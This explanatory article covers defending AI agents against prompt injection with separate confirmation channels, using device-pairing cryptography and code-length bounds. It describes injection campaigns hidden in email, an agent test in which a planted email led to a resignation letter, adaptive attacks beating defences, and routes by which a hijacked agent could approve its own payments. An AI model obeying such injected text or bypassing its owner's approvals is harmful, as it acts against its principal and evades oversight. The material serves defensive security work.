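# Separate confirmation channels as a defense for AI agents against injected instructions

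## Injected instructions, device pairing and the idea of a second channel

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read a mailbox, edit files or move money. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write instructions aimed at the agent. A separate confirmation channel is a second path between the agent's owner and the system, over which the owner confirms that an instruction or action is genuine. Phones, laptops and headsets already use such a path when they pair, and a mathematical theory describes how much protection it gives them.

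Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread email. Someone else has sent one of the messages under the owner's name, asking for the attached invoice to be paid before noon. The agent has access to the business account, so it pays the invoice and then writes the summary.

The owner is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. The payment is a *tool call*, in which the model writes a function's name and arguments, such as a payee and an amount, and ordinary program code then runs the function. Typed requests, emails, web pages and files reach the agent over its *main channel*, the ordinary path for text, and an attacker can write to that channel by sending an email. The message about the invoice is a *prompt injection*, text that an outsider places in what an agent reads so that the agent acts on it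 as an instruction.

Criminals have already tried something close to this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, claimed to be from their own chief executives or co-founders, and carried invoices for around $88,000. In hidden text, the attackers instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the same company. The text was white, one pixel in size, and built from characters that mail programs do not display. The attackers did not ask the agent to make a payment, but getting a false invoice into the queue where staff expect invoices may be enough. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in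 their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it.

The same fraud works on people. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. An agent that reads such an email can act on it immediately, with its owner's permissions and perhaps without the owner looking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of its browser agent, in which an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

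### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the body of each email, one after another. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them, which a well-written email can sometimes overcome.

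Older software had the same weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's name into a database query, a visitor could hijack the site by typing a piece of query instead of a name, an attack known as SQL injection. The parameterized query solved this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so that the database can no longer parse that text as a command. Better recognition of malicious input had not solved it, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Parameterized queries work because the query language has a strict grammar, and English has no grammar strict enough to do the same job. "Please pay the attached invoice" can be an order in one place and a quotation in another. Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training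 reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

Even a model that could pick out every instruction in its input would still need to know who wrote each one, and an attacker can claim to be anyone or to have any authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email includes the claim that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to an outside address, which would look the same if it were true. In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI compares filtering such messages to detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

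### How well defenses inside the model hold

Most early defenses tried to make the model, or a second model monitoring it, resist or recognise hostile text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. The defenses' designers had mostly reported attack success near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to the defenses. An automated attacker generated candidate texts, scored the defended system's reactions and revised the best candidates, and more than 500 people also competed to break the defenses by hand. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

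One of the defenses, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks had succeeded against defenses of this kind as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text presented the malicious steps as a credential check required before the owner's request could go ahead. Repeating the request does not stop this attack, which keeps the request and adds a prerequisite to it. The attackers had plentiful computing power, so the results do not show that such defenses are useless against less determined attackers. However, a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

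Models have improved since. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks (typed in the user's own turn) succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks (arriving through emails, web pages, files or tool results). For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect figure, which leaves roughly one failure in 35, is the relevant one for the invoice, since it came by email.

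A success rate of a few per cent is less reassuring when the attacker can try many times, and sending email takes little effort. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments: 4.7% success after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the test scenarios evidently resisted repeated attempts, though most did not. The setting also matters a great deal. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases with safeguards on and 78.6% without them.

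Tests from outside the laboratories show worse results, partly because they cover older and smaller models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with command-line access, with hostile instructions planted in the files and program output that the agents met while working. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 26.3% for GPT-5, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 often mistook the injected instruction for a legitimate part of the job and carried it out alongside the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so an owner who checked only whether the job was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

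More training may keep lowering these rates, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Willison (2026), the programmer who named the attack in 2022, accepts that training has made injections much harder to pull off, but still advises against deploying a system where one could do irreversible damage. Willison's reason is that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. A payment to a stranger is often irreversible. For that kind of action, an owner needs some protection that does not depend on the model judging every email correctly.

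### Device pairing

A phone and a laptop connecting for the first time face a similar problem. They share no password, and anyone nearby can listen to their radio link and transmit on it. Eavesdropping is the easier threat to defend against. In a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the two devices swap numbers in public and each computes the same secret key, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out from those numbers.

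An attacker who can also transmit can pose as the laptop to the phone and as the phone to the laptop, agree on a separate key with each, and read and alter the traffic while passing it along. Both devices show a working connection. They cannot expose the attacker by sending a plain "is that really you?" over the same radio link, because the attacker can answer it. Similarly, the attacker who wrote the email could include a claim that it was authorized.

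The person holding both devices can detect an attacker in the middle by comparing the two screens. Each device computes a short code from the key-exchange messages it has sent and received, then displays it. In Bluetooth's version, the code has six digits, and the user confirms the pairing if the codes match. With an attacker in the middle, the two devices have handled different messages and will almost certainly show different codes, provided the protocol prevents the attacker from trying out messages until the codes match. Cryptographers call such a code a short authenticated string (SAS).

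The code does not need to be secret. An attacker who reads it over the user's shoulder gains nothing, because the protection comes from the attacker's inability to change what the two screens show. The user does not have to recognise an attack either, because comparing six digits is enough to verify a much longer exchange that no user could check by eye. Bluetooth's "just works" mode, for devices without screens or buttons, omits this comparison, so it stops eavesdroppers but not an attacker in the middle.

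The same method might help an agent check which instructions are real. The main channel would replace the radio link, and something like an app on the owner's phone would replace the two screens. In the invoice case, the system would hold the payment while the phone showed the payee and the amount. An owner who had asked only for a summary would refuse, however convincing the email was.

Pairing theory fits AI agents imperfectly. It assumes that both devices are *honest endpoints*, which follow the protocol and are not under the attacker's influence. An agent that has just read a hostile email may no longer be one. Pairing is also rare, perhaps once in the life of a headset, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day. What an owner can expect from a second channel depends on how much of the theory still holds under those conditions.

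### Two meanings of "out-of-band"

Engineers call a second path of this kind "out-of-band". The term can be confusing because writers on agent security use it for two different things. It comes from telecommunications. Telephone networks once sent control tones over the same channel as the caller's voice, so a caller who could reproduce the tones could control the network. The industry later moved the control signals to a separate channel.

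One use of a second channel is to check with a person. Trent advises that agents should not carry out directives found in email without "explicit, out-of-band confirmation", and recommends calling back to verify changes to a supplier's bank details. This separate confirmation channel provides new information about whether the principal wants the action taken.

Narisetty and colleagues use the phrase for rules that code enforces outside the model. A *gateway* checks each tool call before it runs and blocks whatever the rules forbid, regardless of how the model has been influenced and without needing to contact anyone. A clearer name for this is *outside enforcement*. Progent, one such system, limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, it cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get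 around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, though they caution that this was one hand-written attack on a weak model. Progent also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

A confirmation channel needs a gateway behind it that can hold the payment until the owner answers. If the answer only reached the model as more text, a misled model could go ahead without waiting for it. OpenAI combines confirmation with a gateway in ChatGPT, where a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

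For some tasks, the gateway's rules are not enough. An owner may want an agent to read incoming mail and pay the genuine invoices, which means that text from a stranger must be able to trigger a payment. A rule can cap the amount or restrict the payees, but it cannot determine whether the owner wants this invoice paid. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for outside enforcement. They write that the current answer is to ask the user to endorse the action, which lets an attacker target the user's judgment.

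## Choosing a confirmation channel and checking what it guarantees

When an owner approves a payment, the approval has to reach the gateway, and an attacker may interfere with it on the way. People already use phone calls, text messages and pop-up windows for this, but these channels differ considerably in the protection they offer. Pairing theory has precise terms for these differences.

### The weak authenticated channel

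*Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) describes devices that share an open network and a second channel too narrow for long messages. The attacker controls the open network completely and can read, block, delay, replay, alter or redirect any message on it. On the second channel, the attacker cannot forge or alter messages, so the recipient knows who sent each one and that it arrived as sent. However, the attacker can still read, delay, block or replay those messages.

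Channels like this are ordinary. In one of Vaudenay's examples, a traveller in an airport lounge wants to print a confidential document over a wireless link. The traveller reads a short code off the printer's display and types it into the laptop, which gives the laptop an authenticated channel from the printer. A person can also leave a code on the voicemail of someone who knows their voice, or send it on a signed postcard. Nguyen and Roscoe (2010) describe such channels in *Authentication protocols based on low-bandwidth unspoofable channels* as the product of human work, here reading, typing and recognising a voice.

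Under the definition, the channel identifies the device that sent a message but not the run of the protocol it came from, a limit that matters more for agents than for printers. A device may run the protocol many times, sometimes simultaneously. Formally, all the authenticated messages from one device go into a single unordered set, and the attacker may deliver any message in the set to any run. When Bob plays back the voicemail, he knows that Alice read out the code, but not which of her messages she was vouching for.

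Some channels offer more, and Vaudenay lists three extra properties:

- **Stall-free delivery:** a message arrives before anything else can happen in the protocol, or it never arrives.
- **Acknowledgement:** the sender can check whether the recipient has received the message.
- **Listener-ready delivery:** the sender can check whether the recipient is currently listening.

A face-to-face conversation has all three. A telephone call has the last two, since Alice starts talking when she knows Bob is there and can tell whether he has heard her. Voicemail has none, since Bob may not know that Alice is trying to reach him, and Alice cannot tell when he will listen or whether the machine recorded her.

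### MANA I, a protocol that needs the stronger channel

These properties can decide whether a protocol is secure. *Manual authentication for wireless devices* (Gehrmann, Mitchell and Nyberg, 2004) describes MANA I, a method for pairing a device that has a display with one that has a keypad. The devices first exchange a long public message *m*, such as their public keys, over the radio link. The first device then picks a random key *K* and computes a check value *µ* = *H<sub>K</sub>*(*m*), where *H* is a function that both devices know. It displays *K* and *µ*, each 16 to 20 bits long, and the user types them into the second device. That device recomputes the check value from the message it received and reports whether the two values match. The user then passes this result back to the first device.

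An attacker normally has to substitute another message before knowing *K*, and any given substitute produces the right check value for only a few of the possible keys. Gehrmann and colleagues put the attacker's chance of success below 1 in 8,000 with 16-bit keys and check values, and below 1 in 130,000 with 20-bit ones.

Those figures rest on an assumption that the attacker sees only the message and never the key or the check value. Vaudenay's weak channel allows the attacker to read both and to delay them, which is enough for an attack:

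1. Alice sends *m*, and the attacker stops it from reaching Bob.
2. Alice sends *K* and *µ* over the authenticated channel. The attacker reads them and holds them back.
3. The attacker tries other messages until one of them, *m̂*, satisfies *H<sub>K</sub>*(*m̂*) = *µ*.
4. The attacker sends *m̂* to Bob and then releases Alice's genuine code.

Bob's check succeeds, and he accepts the attacker's message as Alice's. The authenticated channel worked as guaranteed, since the attacker delivered exactly what Alice sent over it. The search in step 3 is quick. A 16-bit check value takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and a 20-bit one about a million. Gehrmann and colleagues, discussing a different attack, suppose that a well-equipped attacker might make a billion attempts a second. At that rate, even the longer search takes about a millisecond.

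Vaudenay notes that either stall-free or listener-ready delivery makes MANA I secure again. With stall-free delivery, the attacker has no time to search between reading the code and delivering it. With listener-ready delivery, Alice waits to send the code until Bob is listening for it. By then he has already received a message, so the attacker had to choose *m̂* without knowing *K*. Acknowledgement alone would come too late, because Alice would learn that Bob had the code only after he had used it.

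A user holding both devices supplies the missing property without trying to. But Gehrmann and colleagues also allow two users to exchange the code by handwritten note, which someone could read and delay. They also suggest a variant in which the code is sent first and the message later, which offers almost no protection on a channel that the attacker can read. Vaudenay's own protocol works on the weak channel but requires more messages between the devices.

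### From pairing to approvals

An agent's confirmation channel carries requests from the gateway to the owner and the owner's answers back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a working version. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes how a user away from the computer can approve tool calls through a chat app such as Telegram or Discord. When a call needs approval, Claude Code generates a five-letter request ID and passes the prompt to a small bridge program, which posts it in the chat. The user replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.

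The bridge determines whether anyone else can forge that reply. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's account, not just the chat room, because otherwise everyone in a group chat could approve the agent's actions. The Telegram and Discord bridges build their list of permitted senders through pairing. The user messages the bot, the bot replies with a code, and the user approves that code in the Claude Code session. The list must be stored where the agent cannot edit it, or a hijacked agent could add a sender.

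The request ID links a message to a particular run, which Vaudenay's channel does not do. Suppose a gateway accepted a "yes" without an ID. The agent asks to archive some old newsletters and, because of an injected email, also asks to pay an invoice. The owner sees the first request and agrees to it. The gateway has no way to determine which request the owner meant, and an attacker who could replay the message might use it for another payment next week. Claude Code accepts an answer only if its ID matches an open request, and the answer has no effect on later calls, so replaying it approves nothing.

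An ID does not protect against stalling. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session that reaches a permission prompt pauses until the user responds. Suppose the owner approves a genuine payment by phone, sees nothing happen and pays through the bank's website instead. If the original "yes" arrives that evening, the request is still open and the firm pays twice. An expiry time prevents this: the gateway discards the request after perhaps five minutes, and the agent has to ask again. People need time to read and answer, so this is about as close to stall-free delivery as an approval can get. An approval therefore needs both a task ID and an expiry time, even on a channel where nobody can forge anything.

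On a channel without acknowledgement, the gateway has to treat silence as a refusal. In Anthropic's design, notifications from the bridge are not acknowledged. If the session has not loaded the bridge properly, they are lost without an error message, and Claude Code silently drops an answer that carries the wrong ID. These failures are fairly harmless because the prompt stays open and the action does not run. A gateway that went ahead unless the owner objected within ten minutes would be much more dangerous, since an attacker could get an action through by blocking one message.

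Blocking messages can still halt the agent's work. Vaudenay does not consider such denial-of-service attacks, which is reasonable for a protocol whose users can try again. But an agent's owner can instead turn approvals off. Claude Code has a setting for unattended use that bypasses most prompts, though Anthropic recommends it only in environments the user trusts. An unreliable channel could therefore weaken security by making that setting more attractive.

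In MANA I, Bob is safe if he already has the message when Alice reveals the code that authenticates it. Likewise, the gateway should fix the tool call before it asks the owner to approve it, and refuse any later change. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could get approval first and then choose which call to use it for.

### Honest endpoints

All of these guarantees concern messages in transit. They offer little protection if the attacker controls the sender or the recipient, and pairing protocols generally assume that the attacker controls neither. Gehrmann and colleagues assume that both devices belong to one user, or to two users who trust each other. Vaudenay's model excludes the operation by which an adversary takes over a participant. The assumption is still standard. *Pair-Fi* (Link, Putz and Hollick, 2026) describes a way to pair smartphones using specially shaped Wi-Fi signals that reveal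 tampering. It considers attackers with sophisticated radio equipment, but treats the participants' own phones as secure and assumes that no legitimate participant is malicious.

That is sensible for researchers exchanging contact details at a conference, one of their examples. If an attacker already controls someone's phone, a better pairing protocol will not protect the contacts on it. With agents, however, a hijacked participant is the problem the channel is supposed to solve.

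A misled model can ignore even an authentic "no", so the designer has to make the gateway the endpoint of the confirmation channel and treat the model as part of the open network. Claude Code does this by sending a reply that consists of "yes" and a valid ID to the program that controls the tools, without passing it to the model. A reply in the wrong format, such as "approve it", goes to the model as ordinary chat and approves nothing.

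The owner's end of the channel must also be free from the attacker's control, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a bank confirms payments by emailing a six-digit code, and the agent can read the mailbox because its job is to summarise the mail. A hijacked agent can start the payment, open the bank's email and enter the correct code within seconds. The email channel still meets Vaudenay's definition, because the attacker has not forged or altered any message.

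The bank's code has to be secret, unlike a Bluetooth pairing code, because the bank takes it as evidence that the account holder is present. But entering the code shows only that a person or program can read the mailbox. A confirmation link in an email has the same weakness.

A browser agent poses a similar problem. If the approval button is on a web page where the owner is logged in, the agent can press it, and the website registers a valid click from the owner's session. In OpenAI's test of its Atlas browser agent, the agent sent the resignation letter through this kind of access to the user's accounts. Moving the button to a separate window helps if the agent can control only web pages, but not if it can move the mouse across the whole desktop.

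Even a phone may be less separate than it looks, because many messaging services run on a phone and a laptop at the same time. An agent that can open the laptop version can read the confirmation request and answer it. Anthropic's iMessage bridge finds the user's own addresses in the computer's message database and automatically accepts messages from them. If an agent could send messages from the user's account, it would pass the sender check.

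The test program in the same documentation is a more extreme case. It sends permission prompts, including their IDs, to any program on the computer that requests them, and it accepts answers from any program that gives the sender's name as "dev". Anthropic intends this only for local testing and notes that a real bridge would check the user's ID on the chat platform. With the test version, a background program the agent had started earlier could approve every request as it appeared.

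Another weakness is that the model's ordinary replies and the gateway's prompts arrive in the same chat. A hijacked model cannot invent a valid request ID, but just before a genuine prompt appears, it could post a message saying that the next request is a routine backup. An owner is safer with a *trusted display*, a screen or window that the agent cannot write to, cover or answer.

A second channel also adds no security if the first one can still approve the action. Claude Code keeps its prompt open in the terminal while the phone request is waiting, and it applies whichever answer arrives first. This is convenient for a user who moves between the two, but an attacker who can answer in the terminal doesn't need the phone. A phone protects a payment only if the gateway requires the phone's answer.

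### When the attacker controls the whole computer

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) works out what secure communication remains possible in the worst case, when an attacker completely controls the computer between a person and a remote server. The person and the server have no direct link. The model may also include a trusted device, which can be anything from a smart-card reader to a sheet of paper. The person can remember, copy and compare messages and make up random values, but cannot do cryptography unaided.

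Basin and colleagues then go through every possible arrangement of links. For each one, they either give a protocol that works, which they verify with an automated prover called Tamarin, or prove that no protocol can. Suppose that the person and the server share no secrets in advance. A secure channel from the person to the server, which the attacker can neither read nor forge, is possible in exactly two situations:

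- The person can read something from the trusted device and has some route to the server, even one through the compromised computer.
- The person can enter something into the trusted device, which has some route to the server, again possibly through the compromised computer.

If no link exists between the person and a trusted device, even an authenticated channel is impossible, in either direction.

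For an agent, the compromised computer is the one the hijacked agent controls, and the server might be a bank or a gateway on another machine. If the owner's only screen belongs to the compromised computer, the owner cannot send a trustworthy approval through it. No change to the dialog, such as a longer code or a second pop-up, can fix this, because the attacker controls everything the owner sees and types.

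The one exception is when the person and the server already share two secret random values, because the person can then send the first to convey the second. Each pair works only once, and Basin and colleagues consider such protocols of little practical interest because most people would have to read the values from a sheet. In their model, the sheet counts as the trusted device, so an owner without a second electronic device could use paper.

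Paper can express only a limited range of messages. Basin and colleagues give the example of code voting, where an election authority sends each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate. The voter types the code for the chosen candidate into an untrusted computer. The computer cannot determine which candidate the code stands for, and it does not have the codes for the others. An owner could use a similar sheet with separate codes for a few regular payments. A list of codes that all meant "approve" would be far weaker, because the computer could display a payment of $50 and use the owner's code to approve one of $88,000.

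Confirming a new payee or an unusual amount requires a channel that can carry any message. Basin and colleagues describe a device with a small display, connected to the compromised computer. The user types a message into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the message and a code, which it computes from the message and a key it shares with the server. If the displayed message is right, the user types the code into the computer, which sends the message and code to the server. The server recomputes the code and accepts the message if the codes match.

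This protects a payment against two kinds of tampering. If the computer changes the payee before passing the order to the device, the user sees the wrong name on the display. If it changes the payee afterwards, the code no longer matches. The computer can still read everything, so the channel is authenticated but not confidential. The computer could also send the same order and code twice without violating Basin and colleagues' definition of authenticity, which requires only that the user sent the message at some earlier point. A real payment order would need a unique number, for the same reason that a request to the owner needs an ID.

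How far this applies to a given agent depends on how much of the computer the agent can take over. An agent confined to a single browser tab is much weaker than the attacker in the model. In that case, a dialog drawn by the operating system, outside the agent's reach, can serve as the trusted device. An owner with only one computer therefore still has a usable channel, but relies on the agent staying confined.

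The model is also optimistic in assuming that the server is honest. Anthropic's bridge and the program that applies the owner's answer both run on the same machine as Claude Code. An agent that took over that machine could bypass the check altogether, even if the owner confirms actions on a phone. For payments, the bank can hold the money until it receives a valid confirmation, but there may be no separate party that can block the deletion of files on the owner's own disk.

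The table compares six ways to ask an agent's owner for confirmation. In the first row, the answer goes to the model. In the other five, a gateway that the agent cannot control is assumed to hold the action until an answer arrives.

| Channel | Can a hijacked agent answer for the owner? | Delivery | Does the answer identify one request? | Protection if the agent controls the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
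| The same chat | In effect yes, since the model interprets the answer | The owner is present, but the model can ignore or reuse the answer | No | None |
| Dialog drawn by the agent's program | Only if it can click or type on that screen | Close to all three stronger properties | Yes | None |
| Messaging app | Only if it can use the owner's account, for example on a laptop | None of the three guaranteed, as with voicemail | Only with a request ID; also needs an expiry time | Some, if the account is open only on the phone; the agent may still post misleading messages |
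| Phone prompt in a separate app | Only if it can operate the phone | Requests may arrive late or never; the app can acknowledge those it receives | Yes, if the app returns the request ID; also needs an expiry time | Good, if the phone shows the action |
| Hardware key without a screen | No, if the key requires a touch | Close to all three, since the key waits for the touch | Yes, but the owner cannot see which request | Weak: the touch is genuine, but the computer chooses what it approves |
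| Device with its own display | No, if the owner has to press a button or copy a code | The computer can delay or drop messages | Yes, if the code covers a unique request number | Strong, if the owner reads the display |

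## Working out how long a confirmation code must be

A confirmation code that a person has to read, type or compare must be short. Naor, Segev and Smith (2006), in *Tight Bounds for Unconditional Authentication Protocols*, consider it reasonable to ask a user for 20 or 40 bits, but not for 160. Twenty bits are about six decimal digits, the length of a Bluetooth pairing code, and allow about a million codes. Whether a million is enough depends on how the devices compute the code and how many attempts an attacker gets.

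### A code cut from a hash

The obvious design uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length string that looks random. The owner writes an instruction on a phone, which sends it to the gateway over the main channel. The phone also hashes the instruction and displays the first 20 bits of the hash as digits. The owner types the digits on the gateway's own screen, and the gateway checks them against the hash of the text it received.

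An accidental change to the text would pass this check about once in a million times. An attacker can do far better because the hash function is public. Suppose the owner writes "Please pay this month's rent". The attacker intercepts the message, computes its code and writes an instruction to pay the $88,000 invoice instead. If the two codes differ, the attacker changes the new wording slightly and tries again, for example by removing a comma or replacing "today" with "this afternoon". Twenty such optional changes give about a million versions, so finding a match takes about a millisecond, as in the attack on MANA I.

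Instructions in English suit this attack well because a model will probably act on any of the versions. The attacker can make the versions look identical by adding invisible characters, like those in the emails that Sublime Security found.

The search is even shorter if the attacker can influence the genuine instruction, for example by supplying a payment reference that the owner copies into it. The attacker then prepares about a thousand harmless versions and a thousand harmful ones, which form about a million pairs. More likely than not, at least one pair shares a code. Cryptographers call this a birthday attack, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday.

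A longer hash stops both searches. In 2005 Vaudenay put the minimum at 160 bits, or 16 short English words, and designers now generally use 256. A related protocol by Pasini and Vaudenay prevents the birthday attack in another way and needs 80 bits, which is still a lot to type.

A better hash function would not make the 20-bit version secure. Mashatan and Stinson (2009), in *Practical Unconditionally Secure Two-channel Message Authentication*, consider every protocol in which only the sender transmits. If there are more possible messages than codes, some messages must share a code. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find two such messages, and an attacker who can also choose what the sender transmits will succeed every time. Even if the message is chosen at random, the attacker fails with probability at most 2<sup>-80</sup> when messages are 100 bits long and codes are 20 bits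 long.

Real attackers have limited computing power, so a 256-bit hash is safe in practice. But with a short code, a one-way protocol gives the attacker everything needed to search privately for a match. The gateway therefore has to contribute something the attacker cannot know in advance.

### Vaudenay's protocol

In Vaudenay's protocol, the phone and the gateway each contribute a random string. The protocol also uses a *commitment*, a cryptographic tool that works like a sealed envelope. The recipient cannot see the contents until the sender opens it, and the sender cannot change them after sealing it.

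A hash function can provide the seal. The phone hashes the instruction together with its random string and a further 80-bit random number, then sends the 160-bit result while keeping the string and the number hidden. To open the seal, the phone reveals both, and the gateway recomputes the hash. The instruction travels openly, but the hash ties the hidden string to it.

For a code of *k* bits, the protocol runs as follows:

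1. The phone picks a random *k*-bit string *R<sub>A</sub>* and makes a commitment to it, tied to the instruction *m*. It sends *m* and the commitment to the gateway.
2. The gateway picks its own random *k*-bit string, *R<sub>B</sub>*, and sends it to the phone.
3. The phone opens the commitment. The gateway checks that it fits *m* and learns *R<sub>A</sub>*.
4. The phone computes the code *R<sub>A</sub>* ⊕ *R<sub>B</sub>* and sends it over the authenticated channel. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.
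5. The gateway computes *R<sub>A</sub>* ⊕ *R<sub>B</sub>* itself and accepts *m* if the codes match.

Only step 4 involves the owner, who might read the code from the phone and type it into the gateway's screen. The code is a random number, so unlike a hash, it contains no information about the instruction. The commitment connects it to *m*.

An attacker who wants the gateway to accept a different instruction has to hold two conversations, posing as the phone to the gateway and as the gateway to the phone. The attacker sends the gateway a false instruction with a commitment to some string *X*, and sends the phone some string *Y* in place of *R<sub>B</sub>*. The phone then produces the code *R<sub>A</sub>* ⊕ *Y*, while the gateway expects *X* ⊕ *R<sub>B</sub>*. The attacker chooses *X* and *Y* and needs the two codes to match. There are only two ways to order the conversations:

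- **Phone first:** The attacker sends *Y*, and the phone reveals *R<sub>A</sub>*. The attacker now knows the phone's code, but has to commit to *X* before the gateway picks *R<sub>B</sub>*. Only one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values of *R<sub>B</sub>* produces a match.
- **Gateway first:** The attacker commits to *X* and learns *R<sub>B</sub>*. The phone's commitment still hides *R<sub>A</sub>*, and the phone will not open it until it has received *Y*. Only one value of *Y* works, so the attacker has to guess.

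Either way, the chance of success is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, or about one in a million for a 20-bit code. In the hash design, the attacker could test a million guesses privately and submit the right one. Here every guess requires a live run with the phone and the gateway, so a faster computer hardly helps.

By Vaudenay's theorem, the attacker's chance of success in a single run is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup> + δ, where δ is the advantage from attacking the commitment itself. For the hash commitment above, Vaudenay's formulas give a δ of less than one in 700 billion for an attacker who computes 2<sup>60</sup> hashes against a 20-bit code. Computing that many hashes would take about 36 years at a billion a second. The formulas treat the hash as a perfectly random function, a standard idealisation.

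The commitment must also be non-malleable, meaning that an attacker who doesn't know the hidden string cannot turn the phone's commitment into one that hides the same string but fits a different instruction. Otherwise, the attacker could forward the altered commitment, relay *R<sub>B</sub>* unchanged and alter the opening in the same way, and the codes would match every time. According to Naor and colleagues, Laur and Nyberg proved that non-malleability is the assumption Vaudenay's protocol needs. An ordinary encrypted value might not be non-malleable, so a developer should not use one in place of the commitment.

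With a *k*-bit code, no protocol can reduce an attacker's chance of success below 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, since the attacker can always guess. Laur and Pasini (2009) credit Vaudenay's protocol as the first to reach this limit, halving the length of the code users had to transfer.

The version above authenticates messages from the phone to the gateway. In Vaudenay's two-way version, both sides make commitments and each sends a *k*-bit code. An owner could use this version to check that a request on the phone came from the gateway.

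### If the attacker has unlimited computing power

An attacker with unlimited computing power could open the commitment early by trying every possible input to the hash. Naor and colleagues proved that the code must be about twice as long to defend against such an attacker. Keeping the chance of a successful attack below ε takes about 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits, compared with log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) for Vaudenay's protocol, so a one-in-a-million risk requires about 40 bits instead of 20. Naor and colleagues give a protocol that comes within a constant number of bits of this length. They also prove that, unless the message is very short, no protocol can achieve this security with 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) − 6 bits or fewer, which is 34 in this example.

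The doubling comes from two attacks that any protocol has to withstand. In one, the attacker first completes a conversation with the gateway about a false instruction, so that the gateway is waiting for a particular code. The attacker then talks to the phone and chooses replies that make it produce that code. In the other, the attacker gets a code from the phone, holds it back, and chooses replies to the gateway that make it expect the same code. An attacker with unlimited computing power can work out which replies lead to a match, so only randomness that the phone or gateway has yet to add can prevent one.

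The proof measures that randomness. Let *S* be the code, *P* the instruction and whatever the phone first sends with it, and *G* the gateway's reply. In a three-step protocol, the unpredictability of the code, *H*(*S*), splits into parts:

*H*(*S*) = [*I*(*S*; *P*) + *H*(*S* | *P*, *G*)] + *I*(*S*; *G* | *P*)

Here *I*(*S*; *P*) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the code that *P* removes, and *I*(*S*; *G* | *P*) is the number that *G* then removes. *H*(*S* | *P*, *G*) is the uncertainty that remains until the phone produces the code. The terms in brackets are the phone's contribution, and the last term is the gateway's. Naor and colleagues show that the attack on the phone succeeds too often unless the phone contributes at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) − 1 bits. The attack on the gateway sets the same minimum for the gateway. A code cannot have more bits of uncertainty than its length,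 so it must be at least 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) − 2 bits long. The constant is slightly different for protocols with more steps.

In Vaudenay's protocol, the phone and the gateway also each contribute *k* random bits, but XOR combines them into a single *k*-bit code. This is safe only while the commitment hides the phone's bits.

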